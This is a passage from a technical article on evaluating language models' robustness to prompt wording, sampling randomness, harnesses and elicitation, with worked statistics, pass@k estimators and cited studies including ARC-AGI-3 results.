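| Per-question worst-case score | 80% | 0% |
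| Per-question best-case score | 80% | 100% |
| Strict agreement | 100% | 0% |

Models A and B have the same mean, and for each model the performance drop and the standard deviation of the templates' scores are both zero, so none of these measures can distinguish them. But a user who gets a wrong answer from model B can get the right one by switching to any other template, while rewording never helps with model A. Taking the most common answer over the five templates would raise model B to 100% and leave model A at 80%.

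To tell such models apart, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the marks into two parts. In the notation used here, with marks of 0 or 1 and equally likely variants, the split is

$$\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i)}_{\text{between wordings}},$$

where $a_i$ is the average-case score for question $i$ and $\bar a$ is the mean over all the questions. The total is 0.16 for both models. For model A, $a_i$ is either 0 or 1, so all of the variance lies between questions. For model B, $a_i$ is 0.8 for every question, so all of it lies between wordings.

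Romanou and colleagues call the second part's share of the total "brittleness", which is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Real models fall in between, and their brittleness reached about half in the tests. This figure is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because each prompt was run only once and the effect of wording couldn't be separated from sampling noise.

### When noise shifts the average output

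All these statistics describe a model's answers. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced six kinds of perturbation through a model's outputs, its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) and its attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens). They warn that robustness claims based on a single measure can mislead.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, identify one internal effect that lowers average scores. One might expect random changes to a prompt to raise an internal output about as often as they lower it. They find that the changes often shift its average as well. For an internal output $M_i$, a prompt $x$ and a random perturbation $\delta x$, they define the change as

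$$f_i(x,\delta x)=M_i(x+\delta x)-M_i(x)$$

and call its average over perturbations, $\mathbb{E}[f_i(x,\delta x)]$, the perturbation-induced bias.

The bias arises because language models are not linear. For example, if an output is the square of its input and the input is 0, changing the input to either 1 or −1 raises the output to 1, even though the two changes average zero.

A shift of this kind can change the answer more often than the spread around it does. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an output is positive, and the output is 2 for the clean prompt. If perturbing the prompt only adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the answer changes 2.3% of the time. If it also lowers the average output by 1.5, the answer changes 31% of the time.

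Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on how far an output can move. They take $m$ prompts, each represented by $n$ numbers, and assume that a perturbation changes each number independently by at most $c$. They also assume that the output changes by at most $\gamma_i$ times the distance that the input moves. Then, with probability at least $1-\phi_i$, the output moves by no more than $\epsilon_i$ on any of the $m$ prompts, where

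$$\epsilon_i=C_i+c\,\gamma_i\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\phi_i}}.$$

$C_i$ is an upper bound on the size of the bias over these prompts, and the second term covers the spread around the shifted average. A smaller $\epsilon_i$ means a steadier output. Making the model smoother reduces $\gamma_i$, but this shrinks only the second term, so a model with a large bias keeps a large $\epsilon_i$ however smooth it is.

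A second version of the bound drops the assumptions about $c$ and $\gamma_i$ and uses an upper limit $V_i$ on the variance of the change:

$$\epsilon_i=C_i+\sqrt{\frac{V_i\,m}{\phi_i}}.$$

This version can be very loose. With 70 prompts and $\phi_i=0.05$, the second term is 3.7 for an output with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

### Subtracting the shift

Subtracting a constant correction $b_i$ from the output can reduce $C_i$. If the average shifts on different prompts range from 1 to 3, then $C_i=3$, and subtracting 2 leaves shifts between −1 and 1, so $C_i$ falls to 1. If the shifts range from −2 to 2, no constant reduces $C_i$. The model also applies the correction to clean prompts, which had no shift, so accuracy on them can fall.

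Zhou and colleagues tried a constant correction and one that varies with the prompt. For the second, they fitted a linear regression that uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict the shift. Fitting the regression requires pairs of clean and perturbed prompts but no correct answers, and the correction adds almost no computation when the model runs.

The researchers tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, on classification tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. For each task, they took 200 examples and made 200 versions of each example for each of two types of perturbation. One type changed the layout, for example from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". The other inserted invisible characters, markup and typos into the text. They fitted the corrections on half of the examples and measured accuracy on another 35%, using layouts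 that did not appear in the fitting.

Zhou and colleagues kept a task for a model only if the model scored at least 70% on clean prompts and lost more than 1% under perturbation. This left 19 task-model pairs for layout changes and 16 for text changes. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy over the classes so that a common class doesn't dominate.

On one task, a model has to choose the option that makes a short story consistent. Layout changes lowered Llama's score by 20.9 points. The constant correction recovered 11.1 of those points but lowered the score on clean prompts by 10.1. The correction that varies with the prompt recovered 16.9 points and lowered the clean score by 1.9. In 16 of 23 pairs of task and model, no constant value was found that improved both accuracy and the two bounds on the training data.

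The table shows the average results of the correction that varies with the prompt. The losses and the changes on clean prompts are percentages of each model's clean accuracy.

| Perturbation and model | Loss from perturbation | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, Llama | 26% | 20% | −5% |
| Layout, Olmo | 17% | 68% | −4% |
| Layout, Qwen | 18% | 93% | −3% |
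| Text, Llama | 21% | 66% | −16% |
| Text, Olmo | 27% | 51% | −13% |
| Text, Qwen | 3% | 55% | −1% |

The average recovery of 20% is low mostly because of one task. Perturbation had lowered Llama's score on that task by only 2.3 points, and the correction lowered it by a further 3.9, which counts as a recovery of −170%. The average over the other five tasks is 58%.

Whether the correction raises the average-case score depends on the variant distribution. On the story task with text changes, it raised Llama's score by 12.6 points on perturbed prompts and lowered it by 9.5 on clean ones, so the average rises only if more than 43% of prompts contain such changes. With layout changes, the loss on clean prompts was much smaller, and the threshold is about 10%.

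The correction also made it easier to prove that a model would answer a given prompt reliably. Zhou and colleagues certify a prompt if the right answer's lead over its rivals exceeds the average shift plus an allowance for spread. The model should then answer at least 90% of the prompt's perturbed versions correctly. Under layout changes, the share of certified prompts rose from 9% to 56% for Qwen, from 9% to 36% for Olmo and from 8% to 17% for Llama. A stricter inequality certified fewer prompts, at most 27% for any of the models.

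In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues extended the method to tasks in which Qwen writes an answer or a summary. They found the direction in which perturbations most shifted the representation of the prompt's last token, and corrected only along that direction. Correcting at layer 8 recovered 69% to 112% of the loss on four benchmarks, but correcting at layer 32 made the results worse on all four. They suggest the method works best when a task's internal representations vary in only a few directions, as the representations did in these tests. The method requires access to the model's weights.

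The selection of tasks makes both the harm from layout changes and the benefit of the correction look larger than they would on an ordinary mix of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also list Llama's results under layout changes for 24 tasks, including the six that passed their filters. The changes lowered accuracy by an average of 22.9 points on those six tasks and 6.4 points on all 24, though they raised it on eight. The correction raised accuracy on perturbed prompts by an average of 13.9 points on the six selected tasks, but only 2.4 points on all 24. It lowered it on nine of the 24, in one case by 24.6 points.

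## Measuring best-case robustness

A best-case score of 1 on a question doesn't measure how many wordings led the model to the right answer, or whether a user would have typed any of them. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of Australia for only one of twenty wordings of the question. Its best-case score is 1, but if users are equally likely to choose any of the twenty, a user who asks once has a 95% chance of getting a wrong answer. A user who missed the successful wording the first time would have to keep rephrasing the question and recognise the right answer when it appeared.

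### Six wordings of 376,201 questions

For MultiQ&A, Cho and Watson used gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to rewrite each of 376,201 questions in five "radically different ways". Separate copies of the model then answered the original and the five rewrites, each without access to the others' answers.

Some questions came with a passage that contained the answer, some with a list of options, and some with neither. The table shows the results in percent, with larger datasets counting for more. The "vote" column gives the result for the most common of the six answers to each question.

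| Format | Questions | Worst | Average | Original wording | Vote | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 85,892 | 69.0 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 97.4 |
| Options | 81,697 | 47.4 | 71.8 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 91.6 |
| Free answer | 208,612 | 32.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 | 53.9 | 67.3 |
| **All** | **376,201** | **44.3** | **63.9** | **68.6** | **67.4** | **79.4** |

The model answered 79.4% of the questions correctly in at least one wording and 44.3% in all six. The difference, 35.1%, is the share of questions it got right in some wordings and wrong in others. Rewording doesn't explain all of the rise from 68.6% to 79.4%, because Cho and Watson used a setting that makes answers vary even when the prompt is identical.

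Their worst-case and best-case scores are the per-question minimum and maximum defined earlier. If $\Omega$ is the worst-case score, $O$ the best-case score, $A$ the accuracy on the original wording and $\hat Y$ the accuracy of the vote, then

$$\Omega\;\le\;\min(\hat Y,A)\;\le\;\max(\hat Y,A)\;\le\;O.$$

On any question where all six answers are right, the original wording and the vote are both right, so neither can score below the worst case. Each can be right only when at least one of the six answers is right, so neither can score above the best case.

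One row of the published results breaks this order. For free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Cho and Watson list a worst-case score of 61.8%, an original-wording score of 52.4% and a vote score of 28.1%. A worst-case score can't be higher than the score on one of the wordings it covers, so the row must contain an error or mix two ways of scoring. Swapping the worst-case and vote figures would restore the order, which suggests that they are in the wrong columns.

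### How well guessing does

When a question has answer options, a model that knows nothing will still get some wordings right by luck. If each try has probability $q$ of being right and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries is right is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Six random guesses among four options include the right one with probability $1-0.75^6$, or 82.2%. For a yes/no question, the figure is $1-0.5^6$, or 98.4%. Cho and Watson give the same formula for random guessing, and it changes how some of their best-case scores can be interpreted. The table compares their model with random guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question, and on BoolQ and PIQA, which have two.

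| Dataset | Model's worst | Guesser's worst | Model's average | Guesser's average | Model's best | Guesser's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (test) | 38.4% | 0.02% | 61.6% | 25% | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| BoolQ (validation) | 33.5% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 50% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| PIQA (validation) | 58.2% | 1.6% | 79.2% | 50% | 93.8% | 98.4% |

gpt-3.5-turbo scored far higher than a guesser in the worst case and on average. In the best case, it scored only slightly higher on MMLU and lower on the other two datasets.

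The guesser scores higher because its answers are inconsistent. Flipping a coin for each of the six wordings of a yes/no question gives six wrong answers on only one question in 64, on average. On BoolQ, gpt-3.5-turbo got all six wrong on 6.8% of questions, or about one in 15, presumably because it often repeated the same mistake however Cho and Watson phrased the question. A model can therefore raise its best-case score by learning more or by varying its answers more, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

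Free-form answers reduce this problem, since a random string of words is almost never right. They don't remove it, because a model may still give each of two plausible answers half the time.

### Counting the tries

Programming tests use the same formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 problems. Each problem requires a short Python function, and unit tests check the function's outputs on sample inputs. The researchers gave the model each prompt many times and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests.

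They give three example problems, on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these values of pass@k:

| Success rate of one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

With enough attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer approaches 100% for every problem the model can solve at all. A best-case score of 90% could therefore come from a model that is usually right or from a poor model given hundreds of attempts, so evaluators have to report the number of attempts with the score.

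The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a model's average success rate in place of $q$ can give a badly wrong result. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but with ten attempts per problem, the first still solves 50% of the problems and the second is expected to solve 99.9%.

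In practice, the evaluator doesn't know $q$ and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Making exactly $k$ attempts at each problem and checking whether any passed would work, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that pass. The estimate for the problem is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

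Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the sample include no success. With ten attempts, two successes and $k=3$, the estimate is $1-56/120$, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for $k$ up to 100.

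Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $q$ in $1-(1-q)^k$ gives a biased estimate. For example, if the true success rate is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two attempts, the observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so this estimate is 0, 0.75 or 1. Its average is 0.625, which is too low. The estimate from the formula above is 0 if both attempts fail and 1 otherwise, and it averages exactly 0.75.

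*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that the estimator requires independent attempts at the same prompt. Some evaluators have instead set $n$ to the number of test cases for a single program. The paper calls this a category error, since running one program on ten inputs is still one attempt at writing it.

Pass@k varies the output for a fixed prompt, while best-case robustness varies the prompt. The same estimator can still be used to compare best-case scores from studies with different numbers of paraphrases. Suppose one study uses 50 paraphrases per question and another uses 10. A model that answers 5 of the 50 correctly has a best-case score of 1 in the first study. With $n=50$, $c=5$ and $k=10$, the formula gives 0.69, the expected score if the first study had used only 10 of its paraphrases, chosen at random. This is comparable to the second study's score, provided both studies drew their paraphrases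 in the same way.

### Recognising the right answer

A user who tries many wordings still has to know which answer to keep. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k attempts. They also measured performance without the oracle, using a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. A single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the unit tests for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the attempt with the highest average token probability solved only 44.5%.

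Cho and Watson's vote was even less successful. The most common of the six answers was right on 67.4% of questions, slightly below the 68.6% for the original wording alone. Yet at least one of the six was right on 79.4% of questions.

How close users can get to a best-case score depends on how easily they can check an answer. A programmer with good tests can run every attempt and keep one that works, so pass@k is close to the success rate the programmer would get in practice, though this requires generating the extra attempts. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia six times and gets "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times still doesn't know which is correct.

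The need to choose also affects how evaluators should set a language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a small version of Codex was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature helps with 100 attempts because only one has to succeed and more varied attempts cover more possibilities. A user who gets a single answer would be worse off with the setting that maximises pass@100.

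### One template for every question

A developer who writes a fixed instruction for a product can often meet both conditions by testing many templates in advance on questions with known answers. For this use, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the score of the best single template, which they call MaxP. A company that releases a new model doesn't know which instructions its customers will write, so they recommend the mean score over all templates, AvgP, in that case.

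The two scores can differ greatly. On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct 7B, a small open model from 2023, had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Its maximum tied for first among 16 models, but a developer who picked a template at random would usually have gotten very poor results.

For a platform with many functions, such as a general chatbot, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score. They first compute what they call saturation, which is high when the average is close to the maximum, and multiply it by the maximum:

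$$\text{Sat}=1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}),\qquad \text{CPS}=\text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}.$$

Falcon's saturation on the rhyming task is 0.43, so its combined score is 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would score 0.57 and rank above Falcon.

However, the combined score can fall when a model improves. If Falcon's score on its best template rose from 0.74 to 0.90 and its other scores stayed the same, the average over more than 200 templates would hardly change, but saturation would fall to 0.27 and the combined score to 0.24. Reporting the maximum and the average side by side avoids this problem.

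The maximum also tends to be too high when the evaluator picks the best template and measures its accuracy on the same questions. If 200 templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 questions, their measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of 5 points and the highest will typically be around 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen template on new questions.

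Faulty paraphrases can badly distort a worst-case score, but most have little effect on a best-case score. If one of ten paraphrases accidentally changes the right answer, a perfect model still gets a best-case score of 1 from the other nine. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked models by maximum score before and after removing incorrect paraphrases, and the rankings were almost identical. A more serious problem is a paraphrase that gives the answer away, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", because it can inflate the best-case score.

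With one template for all questions, a model still misses some that it would answer correctly with another template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variability in the results for individual examples came from the combination of template and example. Using the best template for each question can therefore give a much higher score than using the best single template throughout, as in the earlier four-question example.

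Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much models gain from a better prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives came from programs that search for good instructions or solved examples, using only training and validation questions kept separate from the test questions. With the best of the five methods for each model, average accuracy rose by about 6 points. The increase was 2.3 points for o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, and 12.6 points for the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

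The better prompts changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the usual prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by 35.3% to 34.7%. Aali and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of the five methods, so the best-prompt scores are probably a little too high.

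Almost all of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 61.4% with a plain prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the search programs, so searching for a better wording added little. An instruction to reason first also isn't a paraphrase in the usual sense, because it changes how much work the model does before it answers.

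### Elicitation

To find the most a model can do, evaluators reword prompts and also give the model tools, more time, a better way to store notes and several chances to submit an answer. This search is called elicitation, and it produces a best-case score over set-ups as well as prompts.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that estimating average performance requires many tasks, while finding the limit of what a model can do requires close attention to a few. An AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) may fail a task because a website shows it a CAPTCHA or a server breaks down, neither of which is strong evidence about its ability. A person can fix such problems in a handful of tasks but not in hundreds. But results obtained with this help are a poor guide to how the agent would perform alone.

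*Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that a claim about what a model can do, made without describing the elicitation, is really a claim about one test configuration. The paper cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks. Comparing an old model with good tools to a new one without them could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

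A model's score can depend on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the evaluation organisation Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

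Some low scores come from faults unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. On a set of difficult science questions, the model scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Such differences arose partly from cut-off responses and settings that the host passed on incorrectly. An evaluator who used only one of the low-scoring hosts would have seriously underestimated the model.

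No search covers every possible set-up, so the highest score found is a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its results as lower bounds. It gave models larger token budgets, summaries of earlier work and repeated chances to submit, but it used a single scaffold and left out more elaborate strategies, such as exploring several solutions and choosing between them with a checker.

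The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. The Decoder describes a coding model that appeared to beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment contained the software's later history, including the fixes. The model read these fixes instead of working them out. A search for the best set-up would have favoured this environment.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can change a score even when the tasks stay the same. It is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games.

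The program that connects a model to the games is called a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from little more than a list of past moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of deleting part of it, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

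ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction.

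| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter are each the best of six, one for each level of effort. They differ by 37 points, while the averages over the six levels (44.7% and 98.3%) differ by 54 and the lowest scores (17.5% and 96.7%) by 79. The model did well at every level of effort with the Provider Adapter, but it needed the highest level to reach 62.7% with the Standard harness. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

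The difference arose because the second harness lets Astra keep information that it would otherwise lose. Astra's sensitivity to wording had no part in it, since a paraphrase gives the model the same information in other words. Averaging the two figures wouldn't make much sense, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

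Mixing the two produces misleading comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

A favourable set-up needs a rule about what is allowed, just as a paraphrase must leave the right answer unchanged. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed one in response to OpenAI's July results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He also asks developers to report the settings and the cost.

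Chollet's rule doesn't limit how many set-ups a developer may try before publishing the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. As with pass@k, readers can't interpret the best of several tries unless they know how many there were. ARC Prize's table avoids this problem by listing all twelve results.

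### When the score counts harm

So far, a high mark has meant a good answer. Safety evaluators also test whether a model can help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, and then success is the bad outcome. Let $h(v)$ be 1 if the model gives harmful help in response to input $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let the safety mark be $s(v)=1-h(v)$. Then

$$\max_v h(v)=1-\min_v s(v).$$

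The best case for harmful capability is the worst case for safety, because the input that elicits the most harmful capability is the one on which the model is least safe. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 99 of 100 wordings and complies in the other, its average safety score is 99%, its worst-case safety score is 0% and its best-case score for harmful capability is 100%.

The best case can be too generous a measure for ordinary users, because they rarely try many wordings and often can't tell which answer is right. An attacker may try many wordings and be able to check the answers. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it to comply at least once. Someone trying to break into a network can also see whether the advice worked. The best case is less realistic for an attacker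 who can't check the answers, such as a novice with instructions for a process he doesn't understand.

AI companies have adopted this view in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which says its evaluations should approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from a model. OpenAI therefore tests with its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If attackers will be able to download the model, the tests should also include training the model further.

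Testing a model with its refusals removed shows how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed, while testing the released model shows how well those safeguards hold. A model may be highly capable of harm in the first test and refuse every harmful request in the second.

The framework also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better tools and prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled after two settings were changed, and its developer was at first puzzled by the low score. Such an underestimate does little harm on a puzzle game, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards.

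## Separating wording from random output and faulty scoring

Suppose a scorer marks a language model's answer right when a question is worded one way and wrong when it is worded another way. The change in wording may have caused the difference. But the model may also have picked different words by chance, which can happen even when the prompt stays the same. Or both answers may have been right, and the scorer rejected one because the model phrased it in an unexpected way.

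Chance alone can produce a large gap between worst-case and best-case scores. Suppose an evaluator asks a model each question once in each of six wordings, and each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others and whatever the wording. The model isn't sensitive to wording, but its worst-case score would be about 12%, the probability of getting all six right ($0.7^6$), and its best-case score would be about 99.9%, the probability of getting at least one right ($1-0.3^6$). The average-case score would still be about 70%, because lucky and unlucky answers balance out in a mean, whereas taking the minimum or maximum selects for them.

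This problem affects any study that samples at a high temperature and runs each wording once, as Cho and Watson did.

### The same prompt ten times

Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeating the same prompt. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false. They sent each prompt ten times and compared the answers with the published findings.

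| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Average | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right at least once | 86.1% | 86.1% |

These are worst-case, average-case and best-case scores over ten copies of one prompt. If the ten prompts had been paraphrases, a reader might have attributed GPT-5 mini's 13-point gap to differences in wording.

Cicek and colleagues stress that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. On about half of those it was wrong all ten times, and its answers changed between runs on only 13.2% of all the hypotheses. It got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times, but would have got only 11% right all ten times if it had had an 80% chance of being right on every run of every hypothesis. Random output therefore mattered a lot for a few hypotheses and hardly at all for the rest. Many of the consistent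 errors probably came from a tendency to answer "true", since the model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported.

### Turning the temperature down

An evaluator can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Some randomness usually remains, because the hardware processes many requests in parallel and small rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

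Greedy decoding also changes what the test measures. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and rewording it lowers the probability of the right one from 90% to 60%. Under greedy decoding the output stays the same, because the right answer is still more probable. If rewording another such question lowers that probability from 51% to 49%, the output changes from right to wrong. For people who use the model at a higher temperature, the 30-point drop matters much more than the 2-point drop.

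### Several wordings, several runs

Running each wording several times separates the effect of wording from chance. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model answers wording $j$ correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $m$ equally likely wordings. For one question, the variance of the marks splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between wordings}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{within wordings}}.$$

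The total here is what Romanou and colleagues' split counted as variance between wordings.

Two hypothetical models answer a question that has six wordings. Model C is right 70% of the time on every wording, while Model D is always right on three wordings and right 40% of the time on the other three.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate in the worst wording | 70% | 40% |
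| Success rate in the best wording | 70% | 100% |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.09 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Expected worst mark, one run each | 12% | 6% |
| Expected best mark, one run each | 99.9% | 100% |

With one run per wording, the two models look almost the same. With repeated runs, the evaluator can estimate each wording's success rate. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance within them, the observed success rate of a randomly drawn wording over $r$ runs has variance

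$$\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{r}.$$

For a single run, this is 0.21 for both models. For 20 runs, it is about 0.01 for model C and 0.10 for model D. The evaluator can also estimate $\sigma_W^2$ from the repeated runs and subtract the part due to chance.

Estimating the highest and lowest success rates takes more runs than this. With 20 runs per wording, model C's best wording would typically appear to succeed 83% of the time and its worst 57%, although the true rate is 70% for both. With 100 runs, the figures would be about 76% and 64%.

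An evaluator who can't do this many runs can instead send the original prompt as many times as there are paraphrases. If six copies of one prompt give as large a gap as six paraphrases, there is little reason to attribute the gap to the wording.

### Repeated runs in practice

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, used this design on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each prompt per model. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted them. The researchers then modelled the score of model $m$ on run $r$ of prompt $p$ as

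$$Y_{mpr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\epsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, and $\beta_p$ is the effect of the prompt. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ allows a prompt to suit some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the difference between runs of the same prompt on the same model. The table shows how much of the variance came from each.

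| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Repeating the same prompt produced eight times as much variance in the number of ideas as changing the prompt did. A researcher who ran each prompt only once could easily have mistaken this noise for an effect of the prompts.

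Most of the 36.4% for originality probably doesn't come from sensitivity to wording. Five of the ten prompts used a strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The four prompts with minor changes (a rewording, a formatting rule, a new order and some typos) scored about the same as the plain prompt. There are many good uses for a plastic bottle, so a question with one right answer may give a very different split.

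Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in wording on creative tasks. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and means of movement, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The researchers also ran each of five rewordings of the prompt ten times per model. A model's average score typically differed by 1.21 points out of 10 between two wordings.

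Some of this difference is noise. In the main test, a typical model's scores on the original prompt had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across runs. Two averages of ten such runs would differ by about 0.6 points even if the prompts were identical, which is half the observed difference.

One rewording, "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", raised the score of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average, which noise can't explain. But it may not be a true paraphrase, because "organism" covers plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal. The order of the models also changed between wordings, with a median rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation).

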